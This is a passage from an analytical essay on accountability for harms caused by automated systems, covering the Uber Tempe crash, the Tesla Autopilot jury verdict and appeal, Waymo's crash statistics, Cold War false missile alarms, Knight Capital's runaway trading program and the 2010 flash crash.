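The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

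The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Polk announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, and the NTSB did not publish its findings on Uber's safety culture until eight months later. Her decision removed the conflict, so she returned the case to Maricopa County to consider other charges. She recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

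Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reported that the prosecutor told the court, "The defendant had one job and one job only." Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

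The lawyers also disagreed about what she had been looking at, but the plea meant that no jury had to decide. Her defence said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone, while the television programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. If so, she was still looking away from the road, but partly for work.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. As Fortune (2018) noted, this avoided a court case that might have set a precedent on who is liable for an autonomous car. Outside the courts, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, and Uber closed its Tempe operation.

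### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly attribute responsibility for an action to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and the organisation behind it.

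One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made matters worse by shutting off emergency pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the readings they did have misled them. Early news coverage blamed human error. By contrast, when software errors caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, people blamed the manufacturer. Elish thinks it mattered that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that months of inquiry had already identified the cause by the time the public heard about the problem.

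The Uber crash met the conditions in which Elish expects a moral crumple zone to form. It drew immediate publicity, and video of Vasquez looking down soon appeared on television. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the backup driver could be charged. Elish published her article before prosecutors charged Vasquez, and the outcome in court fits the article's prediction well.

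It is less clear that Vasquez had only limited control. She could see the road through the windscreen, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island depended on misleading instruments. The NTSB found that nothing blocked her view of Herzberg and that the street lighting was good enough. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez was also trained and authorized to brake.

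The operator had less control in practice than on paper, because Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly and had taken away the second person in the car and the backup brakes. The difficulty of the task does not fully excuse her, since she appears to have been watching television instead of doing it. She was the only person convicted, although the managers who decided how she would work shared the blame and were never charged.

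The NTSB criticised Uber's software and management at length, and the technology's reputation suffered. The metaphor of the moral crumple zone implies that this reputation would be protected, so it describes the criminal case better than the investigation.

### Whether it was an accident

In a statement attached to the NTSB report, the agency's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the crash "was not an accident", because it was "predictable and avoidable". This is a stricter definition of an accident than unintended harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object to the label for a different reason, using the crash to illustrate how structural pressure can cause what looks like a simple accident. In their account, engineers turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. The engineers felt they had to impress a new chief executive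 who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

The NTSB's final report, published nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, instead gives technical reasons for turning the braking systems off. Volvo's was off because of radar interference, and Uber's because of false alarms. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on the reporting, also argues that Uber's system braked too often to be left on, whether or not the chief executive was going to ride in the car. But Business Insider, citing employees and documents, reported that wanting to impress him was part of the motive. Uber's executives played the story down. Business Insider replied that its half-dozen sources had all worked for Uber on the day of the crash.

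The technical and commercial explanations are compatible. False alarms explain why Uber did not trust its software to brake hard, but not why it kept testing that software at 45 mph with one person in the car. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in the car, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and drove no faster than 25 mph. It also let its own software brake in emergencies without the one-second delay, and reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed. Uber could have done most of this before the crash, though testing would have been slower, so it seems unlikely that the danger came only from an engineering problem.

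Restricting a car's emergency braking is still a decision when it is made under commercial pressure. Engineers who do it presumably understand that the car may hit something as a result, even if they fear for their jobs. Criminal law has finer categories for this than "accident" and "misuse". A person is reckless if she knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway, and negligent if she ought to have known. Uber's managers knew that people crossed the road mid-block and had caught operators using their phones, so negligence seems a fair description of how they ran the tests, whatever the prosecutors could have proved. Whether they were reckless would depend on how likely they thought it was that someone would cross while an operator was using a phone, which the NTSB did not establish.

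*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also lists the crash among risks with structural causes, and it allows a single event to be both structural and an accident. That seems right here, but structural causes only partly explain the crash. If Vasquez had looked up a few seconds earlier, Herzberg would probably have lived, although the danger from the next inattentive operator would have remained. A manager could have reduced that danger for the whole fleet by insisting on a second person in each car or a lower speed. Competition may have made such a decision unwelcome, but Uber could still have made it on its own.

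## The jury verdict on Tesla's Autopilot, 2025

Thirteen months after the Tempe crash, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, and ran a stop sign at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee told the 911 dispatcher that he hadn't been looking.

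As in Tempe, nobody intended the harm, and the person in the driver's seat was plainly at fault. But McGee was Tesla's customer rather than its employee, and he had settled with the victims' side before the trial. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to decide whether the carmaker should pay as well. In August 2025, it assigned Tesla 33% of the blame and awarded about $243 million against the company. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

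### What the car was designed to do

Autopilot combined a cruise control that kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. It was a "Level 2" system, meaning it could steer and control speed while the driver watched the road and remained responsible for everything else. The car also had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

The best account of what happened is in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims could go to trial. In the owner's manual, Tesla limited Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver" and warned against using it where there might be pedestrians or cyclists. Autopilot still worked on Card Sound Road, where McGee was driving, a two-lane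 rural road, mostly unlit, where people often walk and park. The software evidently detected the type of road, because it capped the cruise control at 45 mph away from highways, but Tesla did not use that information to stop drivers from switching on Autosteer.

McGee overrode the 45 mph cap by pressing the accelerator. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake, but the car kept steering. While he was reaching for his phone, the car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact, for no stated reason. McGee would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

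The two sides disagreed about whether the car had malfunctioned. Tesla said it had designed the emergency brakes for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a stationary one. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought a car that detected obstacles and did nothing had clearly malfunctioned. She could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the brakes or they had failed on their own.

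The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. They suggested that errors in AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but Bloom dismissed that claim, so the trial was about the design. This departs significantly from the traditional rule about machines, because product law allows a court to find fault with the specification.

### Foreseeable misuse

Two claims went to the jury: that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately.

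Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Both tests cover foreseeable misuse, so a developer may be liable for use that violates its instructions if it should have expected that use. ("Misuse" here has its product-law sense, since McGee meant no harm.) But a manufacturer does not have to produce the safest possible design or one that cannot hurt anybody.

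Tesla had good reason to expect drivers like McGee. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention better. Tesla did not respond. Tesla says that NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, rejected the recommendations, but NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

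Tesla also recorded how McGee himself used Autopilot. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla still did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

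In response to the failure-to-warn claim, Tesla argued that every driver knows to watch the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which might not be obvious to a customer given the product's name and Tesla's publicity. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had heard any of Musk's claims, but whether a danger is obvious depends on what a reasonable person would think.

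McGee knew that the car could not drive itself and that stopping at stop signs was his job, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. He testified, "I trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

The driver had never read the manual, which in Florida normally defeats a claim that its warnings were inadequate. Bloom let the claim proceed because the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made the manual hard to use by providing it only in electronic form. The messages on the car's display did not mention injury or death, so she considered them instructions rather than warnings. Under the traditional rule, the operator becomes responsible once the manual gives the warnings, but here the court also considered whether the manual was likely to reach him.

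The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case was the link between the design and the crash. Their experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. They argued that Autopilot had made him complacent, much as the NTSB had said of Uber's operator. Under Florida law, the defect only had to be a substantial cause of the injuries, not the main one. The strikeouts show that McGee was often inattentive with Autopilot on, but he may have been just as inattentive without it. Only a comparison with his driving without Autopilot could show whether it made him less attentive.

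### How a third of the blame became most of the money

Under comparative fault, a jury divides the blame by percentage and reduces what a defendant owes accordingly. The jury assigned 67% to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Hoodline's *Miami judge tells Tesla to pay up in $243 million Autopilot crash* (2026) gives the total compensatory damages, the money meant to make up for the victims' losses, as $129 million. Tesla's share was therefore:

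$129 million × 0.33 = $42.6 million

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The totals for each victim's side in the table are inferred from Tesla's share.

| Millions of dollars | Total | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's side | 59 | 39.5 | 19.5 |
| Angulo | 70 | 46.9 | 23.1 |
| **All compensatory damages** | **129** | **86.4** | **42.6** |
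| Punitive damages | 200 | | 200 |
| **Total** | **329** | **86.4** | **242.6** |

Tesla's damages come to 74% of the total because the jury's percentages applied only to the compensatory damages. The punitive damages were for Tesla's own conduct, so McGee's share of the blame did not reduce them. The judgment did not order McGee to pay the $86.4 million in his column. He was not a defendant and had already settled with the victims' side.

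The result also depended on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% to blame would recover nothing. If McGee had been the only casualty, Tesla might have owed nothing, even with the same design and division of blame.

Punitive damages have a much higher threshold than ordinary liability. In Florida cases against carmakers, the plaintiffs must show "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom ruled before the trial that a jury could reasonably find this, because Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and had refused to, despite the NTSB's warning. A jury did consider whether Tesla had been reckless, which never happened with Uber's managers, but the standard of proof was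 lower than in a criminal court.

The $200 million may reflect the jury's view of how Tesla handled evidence as well as its view of Autopilot's design. Jurors heard suggestions that Tesla had hidden or lost data from the crash, which the plaintiffs' side later recovered. Tesla said it had failed to produce the data earlier by mistake.

### Tesla's objections and the appeal

Before the trial, Tesla had rejected the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the award. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, that the car was not defective, and that evidence about Musk's statements, the missing data and other crashes had prejudiced the jury. Bloom denied the motion in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no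 new arguments.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) set out the industry's case. The plaintiffs had faulted the car for lacking geofencing (a map-based limit on where Autopilot would work), a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replied that none of these was standard in 2019 and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. It warned that manufacturers would stop adding safety features if each one created a duty to add more.

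This argument is strongest on braking. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and may be hit from behind, and Uber had restricted its software's braking because of false alarms. The argument is much weaker on geofencing. The plaintiffs' experts testified that Cadillac had already geofenced its Super Cruise system by 2019, and Tesla's software was already adjusting the speed limit to the type of road. The Chamber's fear about innovation also seems less pressing here, because a geofence would only have enforced a restriction already in Tesla's manual.

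A Washington Legal Foundation lawyer argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla makes no sense because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company can be reckless and still contribute less to a crash than a driver who wasn't looking. The better question is whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to meet Florida's standard for punitive damages. Tesla says it was not, and the Chamber adds that Florida law bars punitive damages when a product complied with industry standards.

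The appeals court could also uphold the verdict and reduce the award. Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla also claims a pre-trial agreement set such a cap. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the verdict thrown out or, failing that, the same cap applied, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

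The cap on punitive damages depends on which compensatory figure the court multiplies. Three times Tesla's own share is about $128 million, which would reduce its total bill to $170 million. If the court instead triples the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages here to no more than its share of the compensatory damages, which would make the total about $85 million, still more than the settlement it turned down. In August 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page still listed the appeal as pending.

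### When no driver is left to share the blame

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, called the crash "not an indictment of autonomous vehicles as a whole", according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. Waymo's taxis, by comparison, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo develops the driving software and runs the service, and its remote staff give a car extra information when it encounters something unusual. If one of its cars had caused the Key Largo crash, there would have been no driver to take the 67% of the blame that the jury in *Benavides* assigned to McGee. The jury assigned no blame to the victims, so Waymo could have owed the full $129 million in compensation.

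Waymo might still pay less per mile than a company that shares the blame with drivers, because compensation depends on how often cars crash as well as who is at fault:

compensation per mile = crashes per mile × share of blame × average damages

Suppose cars with driver assistance crash as often as ordinary cars, and their manufacturer always bears a third of the blame. A driverless car company that bears all the blame would pay less than that manufacturer if its cars had under a third as many crashes. Real juries would not be so consistent, but the example shows why a company might accept full responsibility for a sufficiently safe car.

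By its own figures, Waymo is well below that level. Waymo (2026) reported in September that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The last figure works out at about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The data cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas up to June 2026.

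Waymo acknowledges several limits to these figures. They cover surface streets, not freeways, and places with hardly any snow. Its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a statistically reliable result on deaths alone. Police never hear about many crashes by human drivers, so Waymo raises the injury figures for human drivers, using a national estimate that may not fit every city. It does not adjust the figures for serious injuries, which if anything understates its advantage there.

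The comparison is also with all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims. No comparable figures exist for sober, attentive drivers, who would be harder to beat.

Waymo has an interest in the results, but it publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can check them, and Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, described the method in a peer-reviewed journal. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage. It counted 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).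 In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's newer data show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but the two results cover different years and kinds of crash, so both could be right.

These figures don't show who caused the crashes, because Waymo counts every collision regardless of fault. When a car has no driver, it is easier to identify the company that should answer for a crash, but not necessarily the mistake that caused it. If a driverless car with a good record misjudges a pedestrian, there would be no driver error like the dropped phone in *Benavides*, and there might be no obvious error by an engineer either. A plaintiff using the tests from that case would still have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, or that the car was less safe than people expect.

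## False missile alarms and runaway trading programs

Driving software learns partly from data, so its mistakes can surprise even its developers. Older automatic systems only follow fixed rules people wrote, which makes them about as narrow and predictable as software can be. If they can still cause large-scale unintended harm, the danger does not depend on learning or general intelligence. Some of the best-documented cases involve missile-warning computers and share-trading programs.

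### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command for air defence and missile warning, gathers data from satellites and radars at a headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. In 1979, its computers sent warnings to three other command posts, including that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

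On 9 November, screens at all four posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. At least ten fighter planes took off, bomber crews went to their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

The attack was a simulation. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, test data had entered the live warning computers by mistake. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) repeats the popular version, in which a technician loaded a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion. It says engineers were testing the computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

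Because the simulation imitated an all-out attack, nothing about its pattern looked wrong. Staff recognised the alarm as false by contacting the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, or six, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Wright adds that relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, so some officers were sceptical from the start.

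### A faulty circuit, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed incoming land-based missiles. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's display showed an attack from submarines.

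To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent circuit had begun to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what their system was sending.

This alarm was much easier to recognise as false. Satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to the other command posts, and the screens displaying that data showed nothing. The numbers followed no plausible order of attack, and different posts received different numbers. Within minutes, all the posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false alarm recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

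A Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive if launched from land, and less if launched from a submarine. Detection and assessment would have taken up much of that time. Robert Gates, a former White House official, recounts a 3 a.m. call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. The caller reported 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches.

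The Archive's 2012 account dates this call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The time of night fits the June date, and a circuit writing 2s over zeros could produce the number 2,200, though not 250.

### How much the human checks prove

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the US had not been close to nuclear war, because trained people assessed the data at every step and only they could order a response. Officers assessed possible attacks in a series of conferences, and according to the senators' figures, few assessments reached the later stages.

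| Type of conference | Number from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference, with more senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack conference, with the president | 0 |

GAO counts five threat assessment conferences, because it includes 6 June. Either way, the number is too small to show that the human checks were reliable. If officers misjudged one such alarm in ten, they would still have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of judging five in a row correctly. Over a longer period, the risk accumulates:

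chance of at least one misjudgement = 1 − (1 − chance per alarm)^(number of alarms)

If officers misjudged only one serious alarm in 1,000, and there were three such alarms a year for 40 years, the chance of at least one misjudgement would be about 11%. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but five successes cannot rule out a much higher one. A misjudgement would not necessarily lead to war.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist whom the National Security Archive cites, argued that the same faults could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also thought that defence officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting that the organisation had failed. Hart and Goldwater worried that staff busy tracing false data might be slow to respond to a real attack.

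NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million, changed the format of its line checks and added a display of its outgoing messages. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. GAO expected these changes to prevent the same failures from recurring, but Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction could still cause another false alarm. In 1985, GAO testified that false events had continued.

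### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the US had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the satellite control centre south of Moscow, had to advise his superiors whether the attack was real.

The cause was probably sunlight. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) give their best guess that the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm went off. High clouds could then have reflected enough sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors to resemble a missile's exhaust. Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce background light, but that night it had the opposite effect. This explanation fits with the Soviet Union adding a satellite the next year, apparently in response, that watched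 the same bases from another direction.

Petrov had no radar data to confirm the attack, and bad weather ruled out a visual check. Chatham House, a British research institute, cites an estimate that 8 to 15 minutes were available for checks. Petrov reasoned that the US would not start a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellites had a poor record, and he was suspicious because the computer had given its warning the highest possible reliability rating. He reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds at 50/50. His reasoning about the number of missiles would not have helped in the American alarm of 1979, when the screens showed the kind of massive attack he expected.

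Whether he prevented a nuclear war is disputed. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), a research site that Podvig runs, argues that the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its own territory, so even if all the higher command centres had believed the alarm, they would at most have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces. Chatham House also thinks that the Soviet posture was to launch under attack rather than on warning, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear war.

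Accounts also differ on whether Petrov could have stopped the alarm from reaching his superiors. Forden and colleagues thought the computer might have alerted the General Staff automatically, while the 2022 account states that it did. One semi-official Russian history dates the episode to July, possibly in error. Podvig's case against the popular version seems strong, but he accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

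### Knight Capital, 2012

Unlike these warning computers, which could not launch a missile, a trading program can buy and sell without anyone approving each trade. On 1 August 2012, one such program cost Knight Capital, a US brokerage, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the facts. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

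Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg had counted the shares traded so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, it moved the counting function to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new type of trading at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, whose code they intended to delete. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

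When the market opened on 1 August, the setting made the eighth server run Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept sending more orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw large holdings build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit. At the day's average rate, Knight would have taken on $2 million of unwanted positions in less than a second.

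Staff then tried to fix the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight could have disconnected the program from the market, so in principle it was controllable. But the firm had no procedure for when its engineers should do so.

Every step in the Knight case traces to a human error, as the common argument predicts. But the errors were spread over nine years, and most did no harm at the time. Less than a year before the runaway trading, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market, much as NORAD had displayed a simulated attack. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

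The SEC held the firm, rather than the technician, responsible. It fined Knight $12 million, about 2.6% of the loss, in the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013). The loss itself brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In the SEC's view, a written procedure for a second check of the servers could have prevented the episode.

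### The flash crash of 2010

No single error of this kind explains the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published joint findings that September, which the CFTC lists on its *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. The two agencies described the following sequence.

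1. On a day when investors were already worried about European debt, a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. When they reached their limits on holdings or losses, they began selling too, often to one another.
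3. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. The sudden price change caused other firms' programs to stop trading, as their risk limits required. Buyers disappeared, and the fall spread from futures to individual shares.

Each rule was sensible on its own. A fund that sells in proportion to volume usually avoids overwhelming the market, and limits on holdings protect a trading firm from ruin. But volume is a poor guide to demand when programs are passing the same contracts back and forth. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the fund's program sells 900 in the next minute. If rapid trading between other programs raises the volume to 50,000, the fund's program sells 4,500, even if nobody wants to hold more contracts.

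Later researchers disputed the fund's role. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports an analysis by Nanex, a market data company, which found that the fund made most of its sales after the market's lowest point and that its program never depended on immediate buyers. If these findings are right, the fund is very unlikely to have been the main cause, although a feedback loop between other programs could still have driven the fall.

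*Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites a study that offers separate evidence for such a loop. The study attributed 95% of trading at the peak of the crash to effects inside the market. In a simple model where each trade triggers 0.95 further trades on average, one trade prompted by outside news leads to 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 trades in all. The paper also notes that the SEC blames human error for most "mini" flash crashes, which are much smaller. By that account, feedback does not explain every sudden fall.

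In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to "spoofing", the offence of placing such orders. He aimed to profit from small price movements, and his orders could do so much damage only because other programs reacted to them. The crash therefore involved some misuse, but most of the harm is better understood as structural risk.

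### Connections, speed and time to check

A rough formula for the harm from a runaway program is:

harm = harm per action × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If losses had grown steadily, an automatic stop after one minute would have saved the firm about $450 million, even with the same faulty code. The harm from each action depends on what the system is connected to. In 1980, NORAD's faulty 46-cent circuit could make bomber crews start their engines, but it could not send the bombers to their targets. If it had been able to authorise a launch, the fault could have killed millions of people.

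The sociologist Charles Perrow described this problem in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack and few chances to pause or make substitutions. A complex system has parts that interact in ways its operators cannot easily foresee or understand. Perrow argued that serious accidents are normal in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex, even when people run them carefully. Sagan applied this idea to the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980.

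The theory fits the flash crash well, because trading programs reacted to one another before people could work out what was happening. The joint report found that prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading. That pause stopped everyone at once and gave buyers time to return. Earlier, individual firms had paused their own programs, which took buyers out of a market that was still falling. A safety device that protects one participant may therefore increase the danger to the rest.

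It fits Knight less well. The firm's connection to the market was too tight, but a second technician could have found the missing code days before the failure. Extra time during the event might not have helped much, since staff made things worse while they still misunderstood the fault.

### AI in nuclear command

In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the US government committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

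Human control of the final decision would not have prevented any of the false alarms. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, people would have decided whether to retaliate, but based on warnings from machines. A president with only a few minutes can't inspect the satellite data, just as human review of military targets may mean little if the reviewer has no time to check them. The 2022 commitments are stronger because they also cover the information a leader acts on, but they don't specify how much checking a person must do or how long it should take.

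AI might compare data from many sensors faster than officers can, leaving them more time for judgement. It might also learn to recognise reflections like those of 1983. But Chatham House warns that software trained in one environment may fail in another, and that its designers cannot anticipate every situation. Officers could also become less inclined to question better software, the same automation complacency seen in Uber's test cars. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he knew how unreliable his satellites were. Chatham House recommends keeping human oversight and encouraging duty officers to think creatively about the systems they use.

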